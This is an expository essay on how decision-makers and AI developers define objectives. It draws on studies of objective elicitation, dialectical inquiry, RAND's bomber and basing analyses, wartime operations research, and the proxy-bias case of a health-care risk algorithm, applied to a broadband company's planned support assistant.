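Bond, Carlson and Keeney tested whether people can list their own objectives. In each of three studies, business students wrote down every objective that mattered to them in a decision. They then read a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked those relevant to them, and marked which of these matched something they had already written.

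| | MBA students, choosing a programme | Executive MBA students, choosing a programme | MBA students, choosing an internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 62 of 84 | 70 of 102 | 28 of 33 |
| Objectives ticked as relevant | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Matched to their own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognised only on the master list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

Bond and colleagues describe the gap as nearly half, but by these averages it is slightly more than half. It may be even larger, because students were generous in matching objectives. One student counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as the same objective as "helps me make good networking contacts".

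The missing objectives were often important. In the first study, 71% of students failed to list at least one of their five most important objectives. The executive students ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had written themselves. Of these students, 79% had missed at least one of their top five, and 35% had missed their most important one.

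The internship students were making their decision at the time. They had a week to think, a reminder halfway through, and encouragement to consult other people. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 on average, compared with 7.4 for those they had listed.

Keeney had found a similar gap at Seagate Technology, a maker of disc drives that had bought about a dozen software firms and wanted common objectives for them. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, with prompts about customers, shareholders, society and their own careers, and let them revise their lists afterwards. The average executive had mentioned 14 of the 39 objectives on the combined list, or 36%.

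The executives agreed that the combined list represented what the company wanted, but this is weaker evidence than the students' ticks, because the 36% figure is calculated as if all 39 objectives mattered to all 12 people.

Neither the studies nor the case shows that incomplete lists of objectives lead to worse decisions, as Bond and colleagues acknowledge. *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?* reports that people create better options when someone prompts them with objectives, however experienced they are, which is evidence for one step between a more complete list and a better decision.

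### What helps people list more

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) first asked students why they had missed objectives when choosing a poster for their room. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, 36% said they had not thought hard enough and 49% said they had thought too narrowly. Students in the earlier studies also seemed to think narrowly, listing many objectives of one kind and almost none of another. The researchers then ran three experiments on ways to help.

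In the first experiment, 20 doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic. They then got a second chance, with headings such as "personal objectives after graduating", and added 4.5 more. Every student had both the headings and the second chance, so the experiment could not separate their effects.

In the second experiment, 158 MBA students had only one attempt at listing their objectives. Some wrote on a blank page, some under headings, and some below four sample objectives. The headings raised the average number of objectives from 9.2 to 12.7. But when the students with headings saw the master list, they found they had missed an average of 7.9 relevant objectives, as many as the students with the blank page. They had written more specific objectives without covering more of the relevant ones.

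Students who saw the samples did not reliably think of more objectives for themselves, and they missed 10.8 objectives on average. Bond and colleagues suspect that the samples kept students thinking about similar ideas. Three of the four samples concerned reputation or ranking, so a more varied set might do less harm.

The third experiment compared six requests for more objectives, using 295 MBA students who had already listed an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship. Five of the requests began by warning that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives at first, that the missing ones matter just as much, and that most people can find more with a little thought.

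| Request after the first list | Objectives added | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list, no warning | 0.55 | 20.0% |
| Warning, add any more | 2.77 | 87.7% |
| Warning, add at least three | 3.08 | 86.5% |
| Warning, add at least six | 3.90 | 94.0% |
| Warning, add at least nine | 4.87 | 86.7% |
| Warning, add any more under four headings | 3.56 | 81.4% |

A simple request such as "Have we missed anything?" worked worst. The warning increased the number of objectives people added fivefold, and higher targets increased it further. Adding headings to the warning made no reliable difference.

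*Enhancing the elicitation of diverse decision objectives for public planning* (Haag, Zürcher and Lienert, 2019) describes a field test in Switzerland that surveyed 71 people with a stake in five decisions about regional wastewater systems. The test confirmed the gap, as participants listed only 3.3 objectives on average on their own but 12 with a master list. The results were less encouraging about headings, which did not help substantially. Neither did an exercise in taking another person's perspective.

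Haag and colleagues did not test a warning, but found that five to nine participants were enough to produce the 30 to 38 distinct objectives collected for each decision.

### Memory or suggestion

A sceptic could say that the master list leads people to select objectives they don't hold. An applicant who has never cared about alumni support might tick it because it sounds like something a sensible applicant would want.

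Bond and colleagues point out that participants were anonymous and so had little reason to try to look thorough. Two checks in the internship study also showed that students were not rating everything highly. When students rated their objectives, the researchers included "allows me to mentor other employees", which nobody had mentioned, and students gave it only 2.9 out of 9. Another objective, which only five students had ticked, averaged 4.7.

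These checks are better evidence against careless answers than against the possibility that the master list influenced what students picked. Students had already picked the missed objectives as relevant, while most had not picked the two objectives used for comparison. The ratings would differ in this way even if students had picked all the missed objectives only because they saw them on the list.

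Reported values can also shift without anyone recommending anything. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with a language model instructed not to advocate any value or course of action. Others read a fixed AI-generated text. Those who had the conversation gave personal interests more weight relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma.

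The 2010 experiments are better evidence against the sceptic's view, because students added objectives before they saw any master list. The doctoral students had only headings to prompt them, and a week later those who had added objectives rated the additions at 7.3 on average, compared with 7.7 for their original ones. The internship students also rated their additions as highly as their first objectives, but this is weaker evidence because they had been warned that missed objectives are just as important.

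People do forget objectives they care about, though nobody knows what share of the objectives they tick on a master list are ones they forgot rather than ones the list suggested. For a specification, where an objective came from matters less than whether people still endorse it later, when they know what they would have to give up for it. But the risk of suggestion is a good reason to be careful about who writes the list. A company that sells support software could easily fill one with objectives its product already meets.

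### Language models as sources and interviewers

A language model can produce a master list in seconds. *ChatGPT vs. Experts* (Simon and Siebert, 2025) compared objectives from GPT-4o Mini with six sets published by decision analysts, on subjects such as evacuating buildings and early-stage drug development. Simon and Siebert scored the model's sets from 1 to 7 on nine properties of a good set of objectives, and analysts from the original studies reviewed the scores.

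The objectives scored well individually, with medians of 6.25 for being understandable and 5 for being measurable. But as sets they scored poorly, with medians of 2.75 for completeness and 3 for avoiding redundancy. For building evacuation, the model produced 20 objectives but left out the risk to rescuers and the effect on friends and relatives. It also kept listing means as if they were ends, even after instructions not to. Keeney reviewed the evacuation lists and called them "better than most individuals could create", but not fit for use in a decision analysis.

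For two of the decisions, Simon and Siebert gave GPT-4o Mini some of Keeney's techniques for drawing out objectives, then an expert critique of its first attempt. The scores for avoiding redundancy rose from 2 and 2.5 to 5. Completeness rose from 3 to 4 in one case and fell from 5 to 4.5 in the other, so the extra help did more to reduce redundancy than to fill gaps. GPT-4o Mini was a small model, and newer models, which have far surpassed it, may well do better.

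Language models can also interview people. In *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), seven models questioned a simulated user who wanted a website. In each of 101 scenarios, the user began with an incomplete request and held back further requirements. The best model uncovered 32% of the withheld requirements, and the models learned almost nothing about visual style preferences.

In *An Interactive Agent for Requirement-Driven Candidate Sourcing* (2026), researchers hid half of the constraints in each of 40 requests. A few targeted questions recovered 67.5% of the hidden constraints, compared with 13.8% from reading the request once. The gain was largest for geography, which an interviewer can cover with a routine question about location. Matters of taste are probably harder to anticipate.

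Both experiments leave out the difficulty that Bond and colleagues found, because the simulated users had a complete record of what they wanted and only needed to be asked. Real people often have no such record, so an interviewer also has to help them notice what they have overlooked.

*AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux, 2026) studied 43 pairs of people in practice interviews about consumer apps. Untrained interviewers used an AI tool that wrote their questions, tracked the topics covered and suggested follow-ups. Another group had training but no tool. The interviewers with the tool asked more follow-up questions per topic (3.43, against 1.15 in the trained group) but covered fewer topics (9.6, against 14.5).

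The groups differed in training, and the researchers did not assign people to them at random, so the tool may not explain the whole difference. But its design would tend to narrow an interview, because it built questions around the topics most familiar to the interviewer and its follow-ups had to stay within the script. A developer who wants to find missing objectives should change both settings.

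### A procedure for finding missing objectives

The broadband company could apply these findings in about two weeks by taking the following steps in order. The order matters because examples and other people's ideas can narrow what someone thinks of. Bond and colleagues therefore advise individuals to list their own objectives before any group discussion, and Simon and Siebert recommend brainstorming before seeing a model's suggestions.

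1. Choose five to nine people with different stakes in the decision, including someone who has cancelled their contract. Ask each of them to write down wishes, complaints and outcomes to avoid, alone and without examples.
2. Tell them that people usually miss about half of their objectives, and ask them to double the length of their list. Offer headings such as "this month" and "next year" to anyone who gets stuck.
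3. Ask a language model for a list of its own, combine it with everyone else's, and remove duplicates. Show the result to each person separately and ask them to tick what matters to them.
4. Ask why each ticked objective matters until the answer is that it simply does. Write out the chain, mark the end, and note any link that depends on an untested belief about cause and effect.
5. Merge ends that reward the same thing. Then ask each person to imagine an option that scores perfectly on every remaining end, and to say what might still make them reject it. Add anything new to the list.
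6. Wait a week and send the ends back in random order, without showing who suggested them. Ask people to rate each one and say what they would give up for it. Question any that nobody would give up anything for, since these may have come from suggestion.
7. Decide which ends go into the objective function, which become constraints and which stay out, and record the reason for each omission. The company might leave out call recording quality because every version of the assistant uses the same equipment, and would need to look at it again if that changed.

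## Comparing rival formulations of the same problem

Suppose the broadband company now has a good list of ends and decides to build an assistant that solves as many customers' troubles as possible. Everyone who worked on the list assumed that the company would solve troubles one customer at a time, and nothing in the project will test that assumption. The developers will measure success by counting troubles solved, and that count would rise faster if the billing team confused more customers every month, because there would be more troubles to solve.

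People who share a formulation mostly collect the evidence it calls for, and they grow attached to it as they work. *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process* divides a consultant's work into sensing that something is wrong, defining the problem, finding solutions, carrying one out and evaluating the result. Most consultants probably arrive at the third step or later, when the client has already committed to a definition and may have picked a solution. A developer asked to build a chat assistant also arrives at this stage.

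The article's main example is a hotel whose guests complained about waiting for the lifts. An engineer advised the manager to speed up the lifts or install more, either of which would have been expensive. A psychologist suggested that guests were bored, so the manager put up mirrors beside the lifts, and the complaints died down. The engineer had assumed that guests minded the length of the wait, but nobody had a reason to state that assumption until the psychologist suggested that they minded having nothing to do.

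The mirrors may not have been the right answer either, because they wouldn't have helped a guest who missed a train while waiting for a lift. But with both explanations in hand, the manager could easily ask the guests which one was true.

### Ways to supply a rival

Richard Mason, a management researcher, proposed dialectical inquiry in 1969 as an aid to company planning. An analyst takes the plan that staff recommend and works out what would have to be true for it to be the best one. The analyst then replaces those assumptions with plausible opposing ones and builds a counterplan on them. Advocates of the two plans debate in front of the managers, and each side has to explain the same data. Afterwards the managers write down the assumptions they are prepared to plan on, which may come from either side.

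Suppose 40% of the broadband company's contacts come from customers who have asked about the same thing before. Advocates of the assistant would say these customers need a more thorough answer, while opponents would say the bill confuses the same people every month. The managers learn from the debate that the figure fits both accounts, so they cannot use it to choose between them. *Dialectical Decision Theory* recommends this kind of debate specifically for reducing errors of the third kind, partly because it makes productive use of conflicts over values.

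Devil's advocacy takes less work because the critic attacks the plan and its assumptions without having to propose an alternative. The management researcher Richard Cosier regards this as the fundamental difference between the two methods, and suggests that managers might get the benefit of examining their assumptions without building a counterplan.

Strategic assumption surfacing and testing (SAST), which Mason developed with Mitroff, turns the debate into a procedure for groups. It has four stages:

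1. Specify assumptions. Each group lists the people who could affect its plan or feel its effects, and writes down what it must assume about each of them for the plan to work.
2. Debate. Each group rates its assumptions by how much the plan depends on them and how certain they are. The groups then challenge one another on the ones that matter most.
3. Integrate. The groups revise their assumptions and try to agree on a common set. Where they can't, they write down what they would need to find out.
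4. Build a composite plan on the assumptions that remain.

The groups should differ from one another as much as possible, but people within each group should think alike. *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process* suggests sorting people by specialism, vested interest, personality or level in the hierarchy. For the hotel, it proposes fifteen to twenty people, with the engineers in one group, the psychologists in another, and some of the guests who had complained in a third. One or two members of each group would then meet to agree on a definition.

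At the broadband company, a support group and a billing group might rate the assumptions behind the assistant like this, from 1 to 10:

| Assumption | Importance | Certainty (support group) | Certainty (billing group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer who gets an explanation can read the next bill | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| The billing team cannot change the layout this year | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Customers will describe their troubles to an AI system | 8 | 8 | 7 |
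| Agents will keep their present ticket software | 2 | 9 | 9 |

The groups should spend their time on the top two rows, where the plan depends on something they disagree about. A phone call to the billing manager might settle the layout question. The company would have to wait for the next bill to test the claim about explanations. The groups don't need to discuss the software because it matters so little.

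If both groups are wrongly confident that customers will talk to an AI system, that assumption gets a high certainty rating and nobody debates it. The choice of groups therefore matters more than the arithmetic. The company's three root definitions would be a good basis for choosing the groups, since each expresses a rival view of the assistant.

### What the experiments found

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus in a 1986 laboratory study. Groups that used either form of structured conflict produced better recommendations and assumptions than groups that worked towards agreement. Dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to keep working together.

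Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, looked for an explanation by comparing groups with their own members. Groups using either conflict method produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their average member, but consensus groups did not. Outperforming the average member is a fairly easy standard to meet, since a group could do it by copying its best member.

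Researchers have found it harder to say which of the two conflict methods is better. Cosier varied the difficulty of the goal and the context of the decision and found no significant overall difference between the methods, although the order in which people encountered the contexts did matter. Schweiger and Finger (1984) also found signs that the order of presentation affected results, and concluded that earlier experiments may not have implemented either method properly.

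There is better evidence that some criticism beats none. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that past research found both methods better than relying on an expert's unchallenged proposal. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk's 1990 review of research on devil's advocacy also found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not.

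How much arguing lowers participants' satisfaction may depend on the task. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) describes two experiments in which business students and experienced managers ran simulated companies. Dialectical inquiry left the companies better placed for the long term than devil's advocacy or consensus did. Participants also liked it best, contrary to earlier experiments. Arguing might feel more worthwhile in a game because the players see the results.

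A critic who is only playing a part seems to help less than someone who really disagrees. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members initially favoured the same option, and in others one member disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from seeking information that supported their existing preference. The researchers identified confidence as an important part of the explanation.

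A company therefore gains more by inviting the billing manager than by asking a supporter of the assistant to criticise it for an hour. A language model that argues against a plan on request is probably more like the supporter. But real opponents can also quarrel, and De Dreu and Weingart warn that disagreement quickly stops helping a group's decisions as conflict intensifies.

### Better problems or better answers

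Most of these experiments measured the quality of people's answers. Schweiger and Finger point out that much of the research comparing the two methods used multiple-cue probability learning, in which people learn to predict a quantity from several imperfect clues. The experimenter chooses the quantity in advance, so participants have no opportunity to object that they should be predicting something else.

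Other experiments used business cases, which leave participants more room to redefine the problem. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, people read about a company and proposed strategies for it, with help from an expert, a devil's advocate or a dialectical inquiry. They could redefine the company's problem only to some extent, because the case writer had already decided which facts mattered and they could not check with, for example, a former customer.

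Using experienced participants does not remove this limit. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) studied fast-advancing middle managers involved in strategic planning, but in a laboratory. The designers of the business game had also fixed its scoring system in advance.

Dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions in the 1986 study, and the quality of a group's assumptions is the closest any of these studies came to measuring the quality of a formulation. This is a modest reason to prefer dialectical inquiry when the problem itself is in doubt. A more practical reason is that a devil's advocate can convince the directors that handling time is a poor objective and still leave them with no other objective to give the developers.

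### Paxson's bomber study

The RAND Corporation ran into the limits of a single formulation in its first large systems analysis, a study of how the United States should bomb the Soviet Union. The Air Force provided most of RAND's funding, and many RAND researchers hoped to develop a complete science of warfare. *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997) recounts that Edwin Paxson's team finished the study in the tense period after the Americans discovered the first Soviet atomic test of 1949.

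The team compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs by how much damage each would do per dollar in a campaign of a single strike. The best by this measure was a huge fleet of cheap, mass-produced bombers like those of the Second World War, carrying atomic bombs.

Air Force officers hated the result. Almost all were pilots, and they had wanted RAND to recommend an aircraft that far outperformed existing ones. Pilots have their own reasons to like advanced aircraft, so their hostility does not show that the criterion was wrong. A stronger objection is that the study did not account for how little fissile material the United States had for bombs.

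A simplified example shows why that matters. Suppose each bomber carries one bomb and the budget is 300 units. A cheap bomber costs 1 unit and has a 50% chance of reaching its target, while an advanced one costs 3 units and has an 80% chance. The budget buys either 300 cheap bombers or 100 advanced ones. If bombs are unlimited, the cheap fleet delivers 150 bombs on average and the advanced fleet delivers 80. If the country has only 100 bombs, it can arm only 100 of the cheap bombers, which deliver 50 bombs on average, while the advanced fleet still delivers 80.

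Adding the shortage as a constraint changes the best option. Limiting the campaign to one strike also favoured cheap aircraft, because a surviving bomber is worth more if it can fly again. The team could have calculated another 400,000 combinations without discovering either point, since it would have judged them all the same way.

RAND's researchers began to write at length about what they called the specification problem. They asked what they should be optimizing, and whether anyone could optimize something as large and uncertain as a nuclear war. Their next big study, on air defence, also failed to produce a workable general approach. In 1951, RAND decided to stop attempting such broad analyses of air defence and to concentrate on smaller questions with large potential benefits.

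Some of RAND's own staff remained unconvinced by systems analysis. In *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis*, Alchian and Kessel (1954) warned that such studies could do more harm than good in decisions about aircraft unless the conditions of their use changed.

### Wohlstetter's study of air bases

One of the smaller questions was where to base bombers overseas. The Air Force had asked for advice, and its planners saw the choice largely as a matter of acquiring and building bases economically. Albert Wohlstetter's team came to ask what would happen to the bombers if the Soviet Union attacked the bases first.

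*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) started from an existing plan for basing aircraft in 1956. In peacetime, most of the about 1,600 medium bombers and reconnaissance aircraft would be on 30 bases in the United States. When war began, nearly all those ready for combat would move to about 70 bases overseas. This made sense if the main concern was distance. American bases were at least 3,300 nautical miles from targets in the Soviet industrial heartland, and using tankers to extend a bomber's combat radius from 1,750 to 5,200 nautical miles multiplied its cost by ten.

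The bases closest to Soviet targets were also the easiest for Soviet bombers to reach. Five-sixths of the planned overseas bases were within 100 miles of the sea, where radar gave little warning, and a small number of atomic bombs could destroy most of the aircraft on them. Bases at home were vulnerable too. The team estimated that a single mass attack on the bomber force with 120 bombs could destroy 75% to 85% of the medium bombers if there was too little warning, but less than 20% if they had enough warning to leave.

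The team compared four systems:

| System | Where bombers operate from in wartime | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced overseas bases | Close to Soviet territory | Heavy losses on the ground |
| Intermediate overseas bases | Overseas, but farther back | Longer flights, with little extra safety from atomic attack |
| Air refuelling | United States | Tankers take most of the budget |
| Ground refuelling | United States, with short stops overseas | Many refuelling bases to supply and protect |

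Ground refuelling came out best. A bomber would spend only two or three hours on the ground near Soviet territory, so an attacker would probably find the base empty. A campaign to destroy 80% of a set of industrial targets cost 3.2 times as much with air refuelling as with ground refuelling.

The team still looked for the cheapest way to destroy a given set of targets, but its analysis now included Soviet attacks on the bases. A planner who looked only at the purchase price would have rejected one package of improved defences for overseas bases, because it added 30% to the cost of each bomber bought. But the package also cut the cost of each bomber that survived to fight by 35%.

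The growth of the Soviet nuclear stockpile prompted this change. Wohlstetter and colleagues described putting bombers on overseas bases as a gamble that Soviet capabilities, especially atomic ones, "would be low and remain so". They tested this by raising the assumed attack from 30 bombs and 200 aircraft to 120 bombs and 400 aircraft. The advanced overseas system then became as expensive as air refuelling, while the cost of ground refuelling changed relatively little.

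A strong argument for overseas bases was that a force based there might fly more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period as the same force based at home. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952) asked whether this mattered in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*. The 1954 study found that few of those bombers could fly at once without expensive support. Ground refuelling allowed nearly all of them to take part in each strike, so the campaign took no longer. The team took the advocates' best point seriously and found a system that met it, which fits the recommendation in RAND's *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* to treat analysis as "constructive, not judicial".

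The new formulation soon needed revision. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, concluded that defences planned or recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against ballistic missiles that arrived with almost no warning. Much of the plan for protecting bombers at home had depended on enough warning to fly them away.

The wider boundary still excluded much of what overseas bases did. In RAND's *On the Value of Overseas Bases*, Wohlstetter replied to a critic that a later article had dealt with only one function of the bases, supporting the force that deterred a nuclear attack. They also had other military, political and economic roles, so someone responsible for alliances could reasonably have written a different objective.

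The reformulation should not get all the credit for the preferred system. The 1954 study acknowledged that the Air Force's plans already contained many elements of that system and were moving closer to it. Hounshell also complains that historians have written so much about the basing study that it has distorted their view of RAND. The comparison with Paxson's study shows how changing a problem's boundary can change the best answer, but two cases cannot show how often a rival formulation leads to a better one.

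### An exercise for an AI objective

A team can compare rival formulations on one page before it writes any code. Two people who really disagree should each write one, without seeing the other's.

1. Write each formulation in a sentence, and describe the system it would lead to. If both lead to the same system, the choice between them can wait, and someone should write a more distant rival.
2. Under each one, write the assumption that would do the most damage if it were false.
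3. Name something the team could observe that would come out differently depending on which assumption is true. Discard any observation that both authors would expect.
4. Agree on what result would favour each formulation, and only then look.

The broadband company's page might read:

| | Solve troubles | Prevent troubles |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Clear up as many troubles as possible when customers contact support | Send bills that customers can understand without contacting support |
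| System | A chat assistant with access to accounts | A checker that flags confusing bills before they go out, with no chat at all |
| Critical assumption | Troubles have many causes, so no single change would remove most of them | The new layout causes most of them |
| Deciding observation | Restoring the old layout barely reduces contacts | Restoring the old layout at least halves contacts |

To find out, the company could send the old layout to 5,000 customers chosen at random and the new layout to another 5,000. Suppose 150 customers in the first group contact support, compared with 400 in the second. That is a 62.5% reduction, which favours prevention. The company should also compare cancellations, because some confused customers leave without asking for help. A reduction in contacts of only 30% would fall between the two thresholds, and the company might then restore the old layout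 and build a smaller assistant for the remaining problems.

If the people proposing the rival formulations want different things, no observation will settle which one to use. The team should then record that the disagreement is about purpose and take it back to the people the result will affect.

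## Turning the objective into something measurable

People can agree on a purpose and still judge progress by the wrong number. Early in the Second World War, enemy aircraft seriously damaged a great many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean. The obvious answer was to give the ships anti-aircraft guns, but many other places needed guns too, and merchant ships could get only crews with little training. Morse and Kimball (1951), in *Methods of Operations Research*, recall that the argument about installing them went on for nearly a year. (This is the chemist George Kimball, not the statistician who wrote about errors of the third kind.)

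The guns were on board to protect the ship, and they could do that without shooting anything down, because a pilot who is dodging gunfire may miss. When analysts looked at the records, they found that gunners had shot down the attacking aircraft in only about 4% of attacks, which made the guns look like a waste of money. By that measure, a gun that destroyed every attacker just after it had dropped its bombs would have scored 100% without making any of the bombs miss.

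The analysts then compared ships that had fired at their attackers with ships that had no gun or had not used it. Naval Gazing's *Anti-Submarine Warfare* (2018) gives the chance of sinking under level bombing as 25% for ships that did not fire and 10% for ships that did. This difference settled the argument, because a gun was more than worth its cost if it more than halved the chance of sinking. The true effect may have been smaller, because a crew taken by surprise might have had no time to fire, and a surprised ship is probably easier to hit.

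The Allies faced a similar problem in measuring the safety of convoys. They wanted to get as many ships as possible across the ocean, so the right measure was the percentage of a convoy's ships sunk in an attack. An attack sank about as many ships from a large convoy as from a small one, so large convoys looked no safer when judged by the number of ships lost. They were safer by percentage, since three ships are 10% of a convoy of 30 but only 5% of a convoy of 60.

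Counting ships saved was not always enough either. Analysts had calculated that nets hung from booms would give a merchant ship 44% protection against torpedoes, and about 600 ships were fitted with them. The nets turned out to cost about twice as much as the ships and cargoes they saved, not counting maintenance, so the analysts recommended against fitting any more.

### From a concern to recorded data

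Measurement starts with a concern, such as the loss of ships. Someone then names a construct, the idea they want to measure, such as the protection a gun gives. Nobody can observe protection directly, so they choose a proxy, and someone records its value after each attack. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought this way of thinking from the social sciences to machine learning. They argue that computer scientists often treat a construct and its measure as the same thing, which makes it hard to notice when the two differ.

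Suppose the broadband company counts a customer's difficulty as solved if the customer does not ask about the same thing again within 40 days, which is long enough for the next bill to arrive. Each link in the chain can add an error of its own:

| Link | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concern to construct | The construct covers only part of the concern | "Difficulties solved" ignores customers who cancel without asking for help |
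| Construct to proxy | Something other than the construct changes the proxy | Customers who give up do not ask again either |
| Proxy to recorded data | The records misstate the proxy | A customer who asks again by phone shows up as a new case |

Only the first error means the company is solving the wrong problem, since in the other two it has chosen a sound problem but is measuring it badly.

In the simplest case, a recorded value is the true value plus an error. If the errors are random and average zero, they cancel out over many records. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) treats random errors as a matter of reliability and systematic ones as a matter of validity. More data does not remove systematic errors. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of dating websites, where men exaggerate their height more often than women do, and by more. A researcher who collected a million profiles would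 get a very precise estimate of the height difference between men and women, but it would be too large.

Errors can enter when data are combined into a measure, even if every entry is correct. Universal Credit, a British benefits system, measured income over month-long periods counted from the date a person applied. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, because both payments fell in the same period, and so lose benefits. Checking whether a person's measured income changes with the starting date, as Jacobs and Wallach suggest, might have revealed the problem.

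### Cost in place of need

The best-known case of a bad proxy in AI is the health-care algorithm that Martin and colleagues used as their example. It overlooked many Black patients because it predicted spending instead of need. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan published a study of it in *Science* in October 2019.

The researchers used 2013 to 2015 records of primary care patients at one hospital that had bought the algorithm from Optum, according to *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients* in Becker's Hospital Review. The sample contained 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The researchers compared each patient's risk score from the algorithm with their actual health.

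According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the algorithm automatically identified patients for a programme of extra care if their scores were at or above the 97th percentile. It flagged those between the 55th and 96th percentiles for possible enrolment, depending on what their doctors thought.

Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same scores. In the very high-risk group, they had 26.3% more chronic illnesses, as Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm selected automatically, and the researchers calculated that they would have made up 46.5% without the bias.

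*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions for Millions* (Obermeyer) traces the bias to the algorithm's objective function. The algorithm predicted the future cost of a patient's care about equally well for Black and white patients, so a developer who tested it against that target would have found nothing wrong. But Black patients whose care cost $5,000 were on average sicker than white patients whose care cost the same.

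Cost was a reasonable target. Sicker patients tend to cost more, and other companies' algorithms used the same target. The researchers thought the bias was especially harmful because sensible people could introduce it without noticing.

They took their results to the manufacturer, which found the same bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they worked on a new target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. Chicago Booth says this reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* reports an 84% reduction and says the number of chronic conditions the algorithm missed in Black patients fell to about 8,000.

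Some of this improvement was to be expected, since the researchers judged the new target by chronic conditions, which the target now included. A diagnosis is also a proxy for need. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes, so a count of diagnoses can understate need for the same reason that cost does, though probably by less.

Jacobs and Wallach note that algorithms of this kind assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme. This assumption deserves more attention than it has received. Some very sick patients may gain little from extra appointments, while someone with two badly managed conditions may gain a lot. Replacing cost with illness gives a better measure of need, but it doesn't test whether need is the right thing to measure.

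An Optum spokesman told reporters that such tools should never replace a doctor's knowledge of individual patients. Doctors could correct a score in the middle range, but they had less opportunity to help a patient below the 55th percentile, whom the algorithm would not have flagged.

Later researchers have used the case to study proxies more generally. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) worked with data that Obermeyer's team had released, with artificial values replacing real ones to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost, one using 150 predictors, including past spending and demographics, and the other using only the 128 that described current health. They then tested how well each model found patients who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year.

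The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size and also enrolled more Black patients. Past spending helps a model predict future spending, including the part that reflects access to care rather than illness. More information can only improve a prediction of the proxy, but it may worsen a prediction of what the proxy represents, a possibility developers usually overlook.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a rule for leaving out a feature that does harm because, among people who are alike in every other recorded way, it rises with the proxy while the true outcome falls, or the reverse. Suppose two people each have three past arrests, and police catch half of all offences in the first person's neighbourhood but only a sixth in the second's. The first person has probably committed about six offences and the second about 18. Heavier policing makes the first person more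 likely to be arrested again, so a model that uses neighbourhood to predict arrests will wrongly rank that person as more dangerous.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a way to compare possible targets before training a full model. The method identified the least biased target among total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions, using records from 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. It needs little enough data for most teams to try, although it can compare only targets that somebody has already recorded.

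### How data scientists settle on a target

Obermeyer's team studied a target that other people had chosen, whereas *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how a team chose its own. One of the two researchers spent six months as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company and did more than 50 interviews. A subsidiary they call CarCorp collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and sold these details to car dealers as "leads". Its managers wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

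They first had to define a good lead. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the car that person wanted. They eventually agreed that it meant someone the dealer could finance. Dealers had different rules for approving loans, so the task became to match each person with the dealer most likely to approve a loan.

But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved. The data scientists advised the company to start collecting this information, and in the meantime both teams looked for something they could predict with the data they had. They turned to credit scores. CarCorp had scores for about 10% of its leads, and only as ranges, which its suppliers had drawn in different places. Then the business analysts pointed out that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of a loan, a belief that came from market research and some word of mouth.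 The task was now to sort people into those above 500 and those below. By this point the chain had five parts:

keep dealers → good leads → leads a dealer can finance → dealers' decisions → credit score above 500

The models did little better than chance. Many people fell between 476 and 525, a range that spans the boundary, and free tax data by postal area did not help. The team could not tell whether a commercial dataset would be useful without buying it, and decided not to buy it. The company halted the project two months later.

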